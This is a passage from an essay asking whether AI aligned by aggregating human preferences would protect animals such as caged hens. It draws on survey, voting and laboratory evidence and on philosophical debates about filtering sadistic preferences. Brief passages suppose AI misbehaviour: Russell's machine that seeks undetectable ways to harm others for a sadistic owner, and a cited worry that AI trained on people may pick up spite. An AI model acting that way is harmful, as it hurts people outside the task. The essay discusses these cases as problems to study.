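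Dickens now gives an 80 percent chance that an aligned superintelligence would be good for animals if its makers found a "deep" solution of this kind. If they succeeded with today's popular methods, such as training on human feedback and written principles, he puts the chance at 50 percent. The resulting AI might be ethical, or might take on the concern for animals that people have but don't always act on. It might instead satisfy people's naive preferences, which would be bad for animals. He sees no strong reason to lean either way, so his 50 percent mostly reflects ignorance.

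He thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a future that allows time for a deep solution and a 15 percent chance that current methods work. Weighting the two estimates by these chances gives 70 percent. That figure applies only if people align a superintelligence, and he puts the chance that a misaligned one kills everyone at 40 percent. These are one writer's guesses, in a post he labels as speculation.

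The 80 percent also covers two different things, since Dickens describes a deep solution as something like extrapolation or "solve ethics". An AI that discovered the moral truth about hens would treat them as extrapolated humans wished only if those humans were right about hens. Anyone who doubts that they would be right needs a separate estimate for each kind of solution.

"Good for animals" could also mean several things. One reader, Charlie Guthmann, replied that extrapolated values might lead an AI to replace both humans and animals with beings that produce well-being more efficiently, though it would almost certainly prevent permanent torture. Such an AI would protect animals from the worst treatment, but it would not be good for them in any ordinary sense.

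Dickens expects that a superintelligence could avoid much of the conflict over farming by making cheap synthetic meat. He thinks it would be harder to weigh people's wish for nature to exist against the suffering of wild animals. More knowledge may not help much with this, because many people who love wild valleys already know that fawns starve in them.

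## When weak concern loses to self-interest and when it does not

Critics can accept that people care about hens and would care more after reflection, but still object that this concern is too weak. They say a desire for cheap eggs will usually outweigh a mild dislike of cruelty.

The objection is a claim about an inequality. A rule that adds up human preferences protects the victims of a practice only if

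total human concern about the harm > total human gain from the practice

Suppose a million people keep a million hens. Cages give each person 1 unit of well-being and take 10 from each hen, for a total human gain of 1 million units. If each person has a coefficient of one millionth for each hen, one hen's loss counts for only 0.00001 units to each person. But the losses of all the hens together count for 10 units to each person, or 10 million in total. This is more than the human gain from cages, so the hens get barns instead.

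Now suppose that nobody's concern for the whole flock can exceed 0.5 units. Total concern is then at most 500,000 units, and the cages stay. They would stay even if each hen lost 1,000 units instead of 10. (The cap in the village was milder, because it limited people's coefficients, so worse suffering still counted for more.)

People care very little about any one hen in both cases, so even weak concern can outweigh self-interest. The result depends on whether concern keeps growing with the number of victims. The human gain usually keeps growing, because more hens lay more eggs. With the cap, the rule would ban an industry of 100,000 hens that gave each person 0.1 units, but allow one ten times as large that treated each hen the same way.

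A defender could accept that hens sometimes lose. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, asks what happens if everyone wants something wrong, such as factory farming. It reports Russell's answer that following everyone's preferences is still better than letting one programmer impose their ideals. That may be a good reason not to let a programmer decide, but a defender who relies on it gives up the claim that the hens already have enough protection.

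### A hundred times as many birds

In 1991 researchers asked shoppers at two malls near Atlanta how much their households would pay to stop migrating waterfowl from dying in open ponds of waste oil. New regulations would require owners to cover the ponds with wire nets, and households would pay through higher prices. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes three versions of the questionnaire, which differed only in how many deaths the nets would prevent.

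| Deaths prevented each year | Mean offer | Median offer | Mean offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

The differences between the three groups were no larger than chance would explain. People did not offer detectably more for a hundred times as many birds. This is what one would expect if concern had a cap.

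This result warrants caution for two reasons. Exxon paid for the research after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when it had a lot to lose if courts accepted such surveys as evidence of damage, though the researchers say the company did not influence their choice of topics or how they worked. The researchers also left out 29 percent of the answers, mostly because people gave no number or seemed to be protesting against the question.

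Their other experiment suggests that the questions were part of the problem. Only 3 percent of respondents named $1,000 or more when asked how much they would pay to limit the damage from oil spills, but 34 percent said yes when asked whether they would pay $1,000. Answers that change this much with the wording tell us little about how concern grows. Desvousges and colleagues concluded that such surveys fail to measure what people value, but they did not claim to know why.

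Economists have argued about this for more than thirty years. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* counts over 30 tests with independent samples, in reply to critics who had said that few existed apart from those by Exxon's researchers and Kahneman. Even a survey that passes may not help hens much, because passing usually requires only that people offer reliably more money when more is protected. If shoppers had offered $80 to save 2,000 birds and $160 to save 200,000, the survey would have passed, but they would have valued each bird in the larger group only a fiftieth as much.

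Some of the insensitivity may come from measuring concern in money. A shopper who would give $80 for 2,000 birds, and who thinks 200,000 deaths are a hundred times as bad, ought to offer $8,000, which hardly anyone could afford. An authority that measures concern by what people would pay therefore caps it at what they can afford, even if they care more as the number of victims grows. But this can't fully explain the Atlanta results. If people had valued all birds equally and could afford only $88 for the largest group, they should have offered less than a dollar for the smallest.

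The bird survey counts against the defender's view where large industries are involved, but gives it reasonable support where people gain little from a practice. Shoppers who knew about only 2,000 birds, far away and not especially rare, offered $80 on average. Concern capped at $80 per person is enough to stop any practice worth less than that to each person, however many or few animals it hurts.

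### What people vote for and what they buy

People's shopping suggests less concern than their survey answers do, and their voting suggests more. In 2008, 63 percent of California's voters supported a ban on small cages for laying hens. Lusk notes in *Why Don't People Vote Like They Shop?* that 90 to 95 percent of the eggs Californians were then buying came from such cages.

Ten years later, California voted to end the sale of eggs from hens in cages of any kind. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, report that 61 percent voted for the ban, though only 14 percent of the eggs people ate came from cage-free hens. This difference, which NC State (2023) puts at about 47 percentage points, is known as the *vote-buy gap*. But voters don't always side with animals. In 2022 the Swiss rejected an initiative to end factory farming.

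The gap also appears on issues other than hens. Vukina and colleagues mention a 1976 vote in Michigan, where 64 percent supported compulsory deposits on drink containers when under 15 percent of the beer containers people bought were returnable. They also cite an internet survey in which nearly a fifth of respondents would vote for a law to address a problem but wouldn't donate any of their own money towards it.

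A critic will say that people show what they really want when they have to pay for it. A defender can reply that people face different choices as shoppers than as voters, and that some rich citizens, for example, would support a law to help the poor but wouldn't give money on their own.

In the example with a million hens, a person who stops buying cage eggs loses 1 unit and spares one hen, which is worth 0.00001 units to them, so nobody stops. The same person would vote for a ban, because they would still lose 1 unit but the ban would spare a million hens, which is worth 10 units to them. Everyone therefore supports the ban while still buying cage eggs, and this does not make them hypocrites.

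Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, called this pattern the *isolation paradox*. His subject was saving for future generations. Each person may prefer not to save more, whatever others do, but still prefer having a law that makes everyone save more to having no law. He distinguished this from an *assurance problem*, in which people would voluntarily save more if they were sure others would too. Promises can solve an assurance problem, but people in the isolation paradox would break them.

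### How much the isolation paradox explains

Vukina and colleagues turn the argument about eggs into a simple model. Let λ be how much, in dollars, a buyer minds each dozen eggs from caged hens, regardless of who eats them. Cage eggs cost p₁ a dozen, cage-free eggs cost p₂, and N₁ other people buy cage eggs.

- The buyer chooses cage-free eggs only if λ is at least p₂ − p₁, because switching removes one dozen cage eggs from the market.
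- The buyer supports a ban if λ is more than (p₂ − p₁) / (1 + N₁), because a ban also removes everyone else's.

If cage-free eggs cost $1 more per dozen, a buyer will switch only if avoiding a dozen cage eggs is worth at least $1 to them. If 999 other people also buy cage eggs, a ban would cost that buyer the same $1 but replace all 1,000 dozens, so they will vote for it if avoiding each dozen is worth just over a tenth of a cent to them. The gap between how people vote and what they buy widens as the market grows.

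The model assumes that concern grows in proportion to the number of caged hens. In a state of forty million people, this implies that even slight concern would lead someone to support the ban, so the 39 percent who voted against it would have to care about hens either not at all or too little to affect their vote. The model allows for people who don't care at all, but it seems more likely that many opponents cared somewhat and thought the price too high.

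A gap between votes and purchases would also appear if people's concern had a cap. Suppose someone would give up $20 a year to free every hen in the state, but no more if there were twice as many hens. That person would vote for a ban that cost them $12 a year but would never pay an extra dollar for a dozen cage-free eggs. The gap is therefore evidence that purchases understate concern, but it doesn't show that concern grows with the number of victims.

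Some evidence suggests that other factors contribute to the gap. *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) reproduced the gap with real food and real money. Participants chose between snacks, some of which contained eggs from caged hens, and voted in groups of roughly five or fifty on whether to ban those snacks. Lusk explains the two group sizes in *Why Don't We Vote Like We Shop?*. If people vote for bans because bans affect more animals than a single purchase does, support should be higher in the larger groups.

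According to Vukina and colleagues, the experiment did not support this explanation. It gave some support to two others: that shoppers wrongly believe they already buy cage-free eggs, and that people like to go along with what others do. A group of fifty is tiny compared with California's electorate, so the experiment may have missed an effect that matters in a real election. But a defender shouldn't count the whole gap as hidden concern.

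Ignorance does seem to play a part, since hearing about the cages was apparently enough to change what some shoppers bought. *The effect of proposition 2 on the demand for eggs in California* (Lusk, 2010) found that demand for cage-free and organic eggs in San Francisco and Oakland rose in the months before the 2008 vote and responded to newspaper articles about the measure.

Votes can also overstate concern. One voter among millions has almost no chance of deciding the result, so voting for the hens is very unlikely to leave the voter worse off, and it may feel good. Economists call this *expressive voting*. A person could vote for a ban while hoping, on balance, that it fails. The experiment with snacks found no support for this explanation either, but its groups of five and fifty are again too small to show much about elections, where a single vote matters far less.

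### Whether $20 a year is enough

A bare majority doesn't show how much people care, and the authority needs those amounts to add them up. Woolley (2026), in *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*, estimates them for California's 2018 vote by comparing each precinct's results with local egg prices and purchases. Voters were willing to pay about $20 per person a year for the ban. Their egg purchases reflected only about $3 of this. The other $17 was the value they put on hens being out of cages, whoever ate the eggs.

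Whether $20 is enough depends on how much the ban would cost. Bovay and Sumner (2013) cite a national sample of supermarkets in which cage-free white eggs cost $1 a dozen more than conventional ones, a premium of 56 percent. Californians each eat about 300 eggs a year, or 25 dozen, so at that premium a ban would cost each of them $25 a year, and self-interest would outweigh a $20 concern for the hens.

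But shops may charge more for cage-free eggs while only a few customers want them. Bovay and Sumner also report that average wholesale prices in the European Union rose by 26 percent after its own ban on conventional cages. If the price of ordinary eggs in those American supermarkets rose by the same percentage, a ban would cost each person about $12 a year, and people's concern for the hens would outweigh that cost.

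Both costs are rough because they combine prices from different places and years, but they put the California case near break-even. Concern for hens would lose to self-interest at either cost if we counted only the $3 inferred from shopping, while with the full $20 the result would depend on how cheaply farmers could change their buildings. So human concern for hens is not always too weak to outweigh self-interest, but it can't be relied on to do so.

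Vukina and colleagues describe research by Lai and Yue, who used shop sales to estimate how much extra people would pay for different kinds of eggs. Their estimate for organic eggs agreed with what experiments had found, but their estimates for cage-free and pasture-raised eggs were significantly lower. People in experiments may want to look kind. The difference could also arise because a buyer gets some of what they want from organic eggs by eating them, whereas a buyer who wants hens out of cages gets most of what they want only if other people switch too.

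### Voting for people who come later

The isolation paradox began as an argument about future people. Even if it explains why people save less than they would like everyone to, it doesn't automatically justify the lower discount rate for public projects that it seems to imply. Warr and Wright (1981), in *The Isolation Paradox and the Discount Rate for Benefit-Cost Analysis*, tested that implication in a three-period model with the kind of benevolence that earlier writers had assumed. They found that the market rate was still the right one for government to use, as long as nothing else was distorting the market.

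Laboratory games give more direct evidence of whether voting protects those who come later. Hauser, Rand and colleagues, in *Cooperating with the future*, put people into groups of five, each representing a generation. The first group had a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 percent chance of another.

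Most people were considerate, with 68 percent taking 10 units or fewer. Yet of the 18 pools that should have passed to a second generation, only 4 did, and none reached the fourth. In most groups a greedy minority caused the loss, since one or two people taking 20 units could push the total over 50.

In another version, each member proposed an amount and everyone received the median proposal. All 20 pools lasted to the end of the game. Three considerate people could overrule two greedy ones, and they had less reason to fear that their restraint would be wasted. The share of considerate players rose to 88 percent. So voting restrained people who would have been greedy regardless, and it also reassured people who were willing to hold back if others did.

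Voting protected the pools much better when it bound everyone. In simulations based on the players' decisions, 84 percent of pools survived 15 generations when the vote bound all five members of each group, compared with 1.5 percent when it bound three and the other two could take what they liked. For hens, this is a reason to prefer a ban on the sale of cage eggs to a pledge that only some farmers sign.

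Hauser and colleagues also tested stricter limits, where a group had to keep its total down to 40 or 30 units to save the pool. Each 10-unit cut in the limit lowered a pool's chance of survival under voting by about 15 percentage points, but voting still did far better than leaving people to decide alone.

*Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?* (Katsuki and Hizen, 2020) found nearly the opposite with 144 Japanese students. Each group of three voted between an option that paid the group 3,600 yen and one that paid 2,700. Choosing the larger sum cut each later group's potential earnings by 900 yen. Under ordinary voting, groups chose the sustainable 2,700-yen option about 9 percent of the time.

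The researchers then gave some or all of the students an extra vote to cast on behalf of later groups. This made the students somewhat more generous, but they were free to cast the extra votes as they chose and used about half of them for the option that paid them more, so the figure rose to only 15 to 17 percent.

Katsuki and Hizen think their game was harder on later groups than the earlier game was. In the earlier game, a group that took too much left nothing, and anyone with a little concern would want to avoid that. In theirs, each selfish choice only made later groups somewhat poorer. Most of their students wanted the larger sum, and a vote gives the majority what it wants. Voting can therefore protect later groups only when most voters already care about them. The gradual losses in the Japanese game are also probably closer to what most generations do to the next than the sudden ruin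 of a common pool is.

A majority vote can give a different result from the sum of preferences that the reply defends. In the game with pools, exhausting the pool would give each of the five players 10 extra units, or 50 in total. Suppose three players each have a concern of 12 units for the next group and two have none. The three would win a vote to save the pool, but adding up everyone's preferences would exhaust it, because 36 is less than 50. If instead one player has a concern of 60 and the others have none, that player would lose the vote four to one, but the sum would save the pool. Adding up preferences therefore protects victims better than voting does when a few people care about them intensely, and worse when most people care about them only a little more than about their own gain.

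### When kindness is cheap

Defenders who think that technology will make people very rich put their hopes in those who care intensely about animals. Arbital illustrates the idea with a "parliamentary model", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed for people who are unsure which ethical theory is right. Each theory has limited influence and can use a large share of it on the decisions that matter most according to that theory. If groups of people had influence like this, the people who care intensely about animals could use theirs to protect them, while everyone else used theirs for something else.

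Suppose that only 13,000 of the million adults in the egg region care about hens. (Woolley reports that by the end of 2019, about 1.3 percent of American households bought no animal products in a given month, though not necessarily for the animals' sake.) If cages save each adult $20 a year, each of the 13,000 would have to be willing to give up more than $1,500 a year to outweigh the rest. If better barns cut that saving to 50 cents, $39 each would be enough, even though nobody cared more about hens than before.

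Low costs can protect future people in the same way, for example if someone invents a drum that lasts forever and costs little more than the ones now used for the region's toxic waste.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes a similar argument about bargaining. A millionaire who badly wants coins bearing Julius Caesar's portrait might acquire most of the ones that exist, despite having a small share of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have the money. People can also trade for moral reasons, for example by paying a shop to discount alternatives to animal products. If most people in the future care little about the welfare of digital minds but could improve it with little sacrifice, the minority who do care could pay them to do so.

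Very capable AI might also remove some obstacles to such trades. Forethought suggests that it could write unbreakable contracts and search for bargains that people would otherwise miss. In one of Forethought's examples, people with ordinary moral views keep the Milky Way, while a smaller group of utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, gets every other reachable galaxy. Both groups get nearly everything they want.

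Under a bargain, people who care about the hens have to give up some of their influence to protect them, whereas a rule that adds up preferences protects the hens without requiring this of anyone in particular. Arbital accepts that people who want animals protected may have to give up influence, and considers this fair to everybody who doesn't share their concern. A critic will reply that nobody else has to use their influence to be safe from torture. Bargaining also makes victims compete with one another, because somebody who cares about hens, farmed fish and people in distant centuries has only one share of influence to divide among them, and the same few people may well be the main supporters of each group.

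### When kindness stays expensive

Great wealth makes it easy to give up eggs, but once people have all the food and comfort they can use, they may still have wishes that no amount of wealth satisfies. Forethought considers this possibility for selfish wishes as well as moral ones. Someone who values each additional galaxy as much as the last would see giving one over to the welfare of digital minds as a real loss, however many others there are. When both sides in a bargain have such wishes, they have much less to gain by trading.

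A commenter on Arbital's page makes the same point. Growth might end most conflict between people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens in the world at large, and satisfying one of those preferences uses resources that could have satisfied another.

Bargaining also creates an opportunity for threats. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Bob has less left for what he values if he gives in, but if he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer only because he cared about them. If treating animals well takes few resources, hurting them probably does too, and the more Bob cares, the more Alice can demand. A rule that adds up people's sincere preferences isn't vulnerable to such threats, because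 Alice doesn't actually want the animals to suffer, but whoever applies the rule would have to be able to tell if she pretended that she did.

Technology helps hens because people want eggs and don't particularly want hens to be in cages. It helps much less if people want something that can't be separated from the harm. In Arbital's "selfish bastards" problem, for example, an imagined 90 percent of people would, even after reflection, let people create artificial people and hurt them. They would enjoy being "personal God-Emperors" so much that their gain would outweigh even the strong opposition of everyone else.

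If each of the 90 percent gained 100 units, the remaining 10 percent would each need a concern of more than 900 units to stop them. With gains this large, a small but committed minority no longer decides the matter. Perhaps engineers could supply the emperors with subjects who only seemed to have feelings. That would satisfy people who want obedience and don't mind whether their subjects feel anything, but not people who want to rule over subjects who do.

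Arbital presents this as a problem for the AI's builders if they belong to the horrified minority. The outcome isn't better by their own standards, and their other reasons for giving everyone an equal say also fail. Being fair to the 90 percent would be unfair to the artificial people. The 90 percent aren't supporting the project, so overruling them wouldn't betray any supporters.

The hypothetical 90 percent may be far more callous than real people would be after reflection. But Arbital's earlier claim that a small minority could protect animals rested on a guess that other people would gain little from hurting them. If that guess is wrong, the rule protects nobody outside the base. As a remedy, Arbital suggests running the extrapolation again without the parts of people that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power.

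## Counting kind preferences while excluding cruel ones

If nobody cares about a hen, the authority will hurt her for any human gain, however small. If someone wishes her harm, the authority may hurt her even when satisfying that wish is the only gain.

In the village with 10,000 hens, each of the 1,000 villagers had a coefficient of 0.00001 for each hen, so every hen had an effective weight of 0.01. Suppose a man moves in and takes a dislike to one hen, with a coefficient of −0.02 for her. He has a *sadistic preference*, a wish for another to come to harm for the sake of the harm itself. The hen's weight is now 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01. Her pain therefore counts as a gain under the rule, and an authority that followed the rule would look for ways to cause her more pain.

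The newcomer doesn't have to be especially cruel. He would give up one unit of his own well-being only if doing so made her lose more than 50, and his ill will towards her is a fifth as strong as each neighbour's total concern for hens. But he directs all of it at her alone, whereas the neighbours divide their concern among 10,000 hens.

If he disliked the hermit just as much, the hermit's weight would fall only from 1 to 0.98. Direct standing doesn't make people completely safe, since 50 such enemies would reduce the hermit's weight to zero. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) quotes an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a majority is so prejudiced against a small minority that the sum of everyone's preferences might favour removing it. One mildly cruel man is enough to put a hen in that position.

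### Count everything, count nothing, or filter

A defender of the reply can let the authority count all other-regarding preferences, count none of them, or apply a *filter* that removes some before adding up the rest. Counting all of them gives the hen a weight of −0.01, counting none gives her 0, and filtering out the newcomer's malice gives her 0.01.

The philosopher R. M. Hare defended counting every preference, including cruel ones. He conceded that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering this would cause, it ought to be satisfied, but he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had such an intense desire. Chang replies that however mild the desire is, the sum favours persecution once there are enough Nazis for each Jew. For the same reason, Chang wants to exclude such preferences entirely rather than discount them. If the authority counted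 the newcomer's malice at a tenth of its strength, the hen's weight would recover to 0.008, but five more people like him would push it below zero again.

Hare's defence also depends on including the victim's suffering in the sum, since it will nearly always outweigh the pleasure of causing it. A unit of the hermit's pain subtracts 1 and gives the newcomer only 0.02. But the sum leaves out the hen's own pain and includes only the villagers' feelings about it, which come to 0.01. So a case that Hare could dismiss as fantastic when the victim is a person is quite ordinary when the victim is a hen.

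Ronald Dworkin thought that utilitarians should count none of these preferences. He distinguished *personal* preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from *external* preferences, which are about what other people get. A white applicant to a segregated law school may favour segregation because it improves his chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. Dworkin objected that counting external preferences makes a person's prospects depend on how much respect or affection others have for them, which he called double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered that leaving them out would be "undercounting", since it ignores part of what some people want.

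Dworkin later argued that a theory that gives everyone's preferences equal weight can't be neutral towards a Nazi's preference that Jews' preferences count for less. Chang doubts that this is strictly a contradiction, because someone can think a political view false and still count the wishes of those who hold it. But counting those wishes puts that person in the odd position of carrying out views they are trying to defeat.

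Dworkin would exclude contemptuous preferences and also kind ones, such as the extra pleasure that a white man with no ill will towards anybody takes in other white people's success. This would stop the newcomer from turning a hen's pain into a gain, but it would also give her pain a weight of zero, so saving one cent would outweigh it. Dworkin objects to letting people's prospects depend on other people's affection, and the hen's prospects depend on it entirely. If his reasoning applies to hens at all, it is a reason to give them direct standing.

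Dworkin's distinction may not even stop the newcomer. Chang points out that Dworkin never specified what counts as a "good", and suggests that he may have meant something narrow, like a person's own sensory or physical experiences. But watching a hen suffer is a sensory experience, so the authority could class the newcomer's wish as a taste in entertainment. If it did, and classed the villagers' concern as an external preference, the hen's weight would fall to −0.02, lower than if it had counted every preference.

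Chang accepts the distinction but thinks Dworkin takes it too far. Dworkin would ignore even an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more, and by that logic a planner should treat the effort environmentalists put into recycling as a distortion to correct. Chang would respect people's moral views where they shape their own lives and ignore them where they concern how others live, so a wish not to come across pornography in public would count. Chang is writing about fairness among people, and applying this rule to hens gives a perverse result. In the version of the egg case with hedges, the authority would count the $9 residents would pay to avoid seeing caged hens and ignore the $16 they would pay for the hens' sake.

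The selective filter comes from the economist John Harsanyi's 1977 essay *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*. He wanted to add up people's "true" preferences, those they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a suitable state of mind. But he excluded preferences based on "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", even when they were true in this sense. In his view, people's moral commitments to one another rest on general goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another out of spite. Someone who bears ill will remains a member of the moral community, "but not with his whole personality", so his hostile preferences do not count.

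Russell agrees. Without the exclusion, he argues, a machine working for a sadistic owner would look for legal or undetectable ways to harm others and report back so that the owner could enjoy the harm. He thinks designers can reasonably put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales of justice".

Robert Goodin, who also proposed that sympathetic humans represent nature's interests, gave the method its name. Critics who worry about sadists usually want to protect their victims with rights. Goodin (1995), *Laundering preferences*, an essay first published in 1986, calls this retreat from utility to rights premature, because one can first clean up a set of preferences by considering, among other things, why people hold them. Economists tend to leave this information out and treat a preference as a bare ranking of outcomes. As Chang explains, Goodin looks for the justification for laundering in the procedure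 itself, since choosing to settle matters by adding up preferences affects which preferences can count.

### What could justify the filter

The reply needs a reason to exclude cruel preferences about hens that isn't also a reason to exclude kind ones. That reason can't give hens direct standing, because the reply is supposed to show that hens can be protected without it.

The obvious reason to ignore a man's wish to torture a hen is that torture hurts the hen. Filters that protect people work in a similar way. Chang cites a 1984 case in which the United States Supreme Court held that a state couldn't take a child from a divorced mother because of other people's prejudice against her interracial remarriage. The court was protecting the mother's own rights. If the hen's pain is a good enough reason to ignore what the man wants, then her interest matters whether or not anyone cares about her,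 and she has some direct standing.

A defender could accept this but limit the concession. A city can ban dogfighting without giving dogs a share of its budget, and an authority might exclude malicious preferences for a hen's sake without weighing her interests against the price of eggs. This position is coherent and probably close to what many people believe, but a defender still needs to explain why the hen's pain counts when one man wants it but not when causing it saves a million people money.

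It is also hard to reconcile with Russell's objection that a machine that gave animals more weight than people give them would override the people it was meant to serve. The filter overrides the newcomer by raising the hen's weight from −0.01 to 0.01. Anyone who accepts that already accepts that the weight people give an animal can be wrong.

Ignoring the newcomer because his wishes upset the neighbours would count their feelings twice, since the authority has already counted them and they came to 0.01. The same reasoning would allow the authority to ignore the neighbours because their kindness annoys him.

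A better version of this defence is that people may mind deliberate torture much more than other suffering, so their coefficient for a hen may rise when somebody hurts her for fun. If it doubled to 0.00002, her weight would be back to zero, and if it rose to 0.001, the villagers could outweigh nearly 50 such sadists, which would make the filter unnecessary in most villages. The villagers might also want an authority that ignores sadists, which is itself a preference about how to run the village. But either way, the hen is safe only while enough people feel like this, and a filter is supposed to help when they don't.

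Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill doesn't depend on how many people object, so it looks more secure. But he describes a community whose members owe each other goodwill, and the victim in his example is "a third person". If the hen is a member, the authority should presumably count her preferences directly, as it does other members'. If she isn't, the newcomer can have goodwill towards every member and still enjoy tormenting her.

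Harsanyi's best defence is that goodwill is a trait of the person who has it, and it limits what they will help others do. A kind shopkeeper might refuse to sell the newcomer a cattle prod without thinking that hens have claims against anybody. This is a believable account of kindness, but it is hard to explain what the shopkeeper is responding to, if not the hen's pain, and why the same kindness allows the shop to sell eggs from caged hens.

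Besides malice, a filter that admitted only impartial goodwill would remove much ordinary affection, including the preference for dogs over pigs. Chang notes that Harsanyi at first counted people's special concern for family and friends, though it is partial. But by *Problems with Act-Utilitarianism and with Malevolent Preferences* (1988), Harsanyi had abandoned his selective filter and accepted Dworkin's view that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences, including kind ones, which gives the hen a weight of zero.

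Goodin's idea that the procedure itself rules out some preferences has a similar limit. Counting everyone's preferences equally makes sense only if they matter equally, so a wish that some person's preferences be frustrated conflicts with the reason for counting them equally. But the authority doesn't count the hen's preferences, so a wish to frustrate them doesn't conflict with its procedure.

### Whether cruelty is a mistake

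Knowing more would make some people less cruel, but a defender may still need these arguments for the others. Arbital's campaigner against green shoes was malicious because of an error. If the newcomer dislikes the hen because he thinks she pecked his daughter, he may relent on learning that a different hen did it. But Harsanyi thought antisocial preferences might well survive full information and careful reasoning, so he wanted a separate rule to exclude them.

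Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) looked for cruelty in ordinary people in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*. They recruited 71 participants for a supposed study of personality and tolerance for challenging jobs. Each had to choose between killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets and enduring pain from ice water. The killing machine was a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching sound but, unknown to participants, didn't harm the pill bugs inside.

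Freethought Blogs' *Everyday sadism* (2013), which reprints an account of the experiment, reports that 33.8 percent chose the toilets, 12.7 percent chose the ice water, and 26.8 percent chose to help kill bugs. That leaves about 27 percent who chose to kill the bugs themselves, so more than half preferred killing bugs or helping to kill them to the alternatives. Someone who cares nothing about bugs and hates cleaning toilets would make the same choice, so this doesn't show that half of the participants were sadists. But participants who scored higher for sadism volunteered to kill bugs more often.

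The second experiment separated malice from indifference more cleanly. When participants could easily blast an innocent opponent with noise, several unpleasant personality traits predicted who would do it. But when they first had to complete a boring task, crossing out letters in a Latin text, only the sadists were willing to do it for the chance to hurt someone, according to the British Psychological Society's *A laboratory study of "everyday sadism"*. An indifferent person would have no reason to do the task. The sadists accepted a small loss of their own well-being to impose a larger loss on someone else, which the model represents with a negative coefficient.

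These experiments were small and don't show how many people in a village would have such a coefficient, or for which animals. But they make it doubtful that sadism is a kind of ignorance. People who chose the grinder because they liked the crunch understood what it was supposed to do to the bugs. A sadist who learned that hens feel more pain than he had thought might want to hurt them more.

Cruelty toward particular targets seems to be more common than indiscriminate cruelty. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton review what is known about human spite and conclude that a general wish to impose large harms on others is rare, preferences for harming members of other groups are more widespread, and a wish to punish perceived wrongdoing is found everywhere. They worry that AI systems trained to imitate people might pick up such preferences.

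### When one person in a hundred wants a hell

Rare sadists can be very powerful under some rules, including Bostrom's parliamentary model, which Arbital relied on to protect animals. Groups in that model bargain, and what each can demand depends on what would happen if the talks failed. In Bostrom's original version, a lottery would then give each participant an equal chance of deciding everything.

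Thomas Cederborg noticed that the lottery can be worse for an ordinary person than an empty future if a few participants sincerely want others to suffer. Suppose an empty future is worth 0 to an ordinary person, heaven 1, and hell −100. If 99 percent of people would create heaven for everyone if they won, and 1 percent would create hell for everyone but themselves, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to an ordinary person.

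Ordinary people would therefore accept any deal worth more than −0.01. They would even let the 1 percent take every resource in the universe in exchange for not hurting anybody, since that deal is worth 0. If the sadists were half a percent, the lottery would be worth 0.495 to everyone else, so the sadists could still bargain them down to about half the value of heaven. Better lie detection wouldn't help, because the sadists really do want to hurt people, unlike Forethought's Alice, who threatened to mistreat animals only so that Bob would pay her.

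Yudkowsky conceded in a 2023 note on Arbital that this problem was more than enough reason not to start from the lottery. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, potentially including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement his proposal. He didn't say in the note what the bargaining should start from instead. Whatever replaces the lottery, a model that lets a small group get its way because it cares intensely has to prevent intense hatred from having the same effect.

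Hens face a different danger. Suppose the 1 percent want a hell that contains only hens, and ordinary people would mind it as much as losing a hundredth of heaven. The lottery is then worth about 0.99 to ordinary people, so the sadists have hardly any power over them. But ordinary people would also give up no more than a hundredth of heaven to save the hens.

### A filter based on poetic justice

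Arbital also proposes a filter, for the hypothetical case in which 90 percent of people are "selfish bastards." The AI would first work out what everyone alive would want after extrapolation. It would then do the same for the people who contributed to the project, who could approve or reject the first result but not amend it. The AI would ignore any hope they had of a better deal in the next round, so that their vote reflected only whether the result was too horrible to allow.

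If the contributors rejected it, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out the parts of them that would disregard others if given unchecked power. The contributors would then vote again. If they rejected the second result too, the AI would shut down safely and leave people to reconsider.

Arbital justifies this as poetic justice. People who think it is fine to act without regard for others have little ground to complain when the AI's builders act without regard for them. This defends the reply better than Harsanyi's argument does, because it answers the person whose preference the filter removes without needing to mention the victim's interest. It applies to indifference as well as malice.

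The result then depends on who counts as "others". If hens count, the filter removes a part of nearly everybody, since people already have unchecked power over hens and most use it to buy cheap eggs. The builders would also have decided in advance that people must care about hens, whatever the extrapolated humans thought. If only humans count, someone who is considerate towards every human being but tortures hens still passes. The artificial people in Arbital's example aren't part of the base, which suggests the wider meaning. Yet elsewhere Arbital expects people who want animals protected to spend their own influence on it.

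Even on the wider meaning, the filter applies only after the contributors have rejected the first result, so it never applies if they don't much mind what happens to hens.

### Bullfights, feuds and envy

Any filter needs a test for which preferences to remove. Harsanyi mentions an earlier philosopher, Leonard Nelson, who held that people must respect only one another's legitimate interests but gave no clear criterion for which interests are legitimate. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward, but he left it for another occasion.

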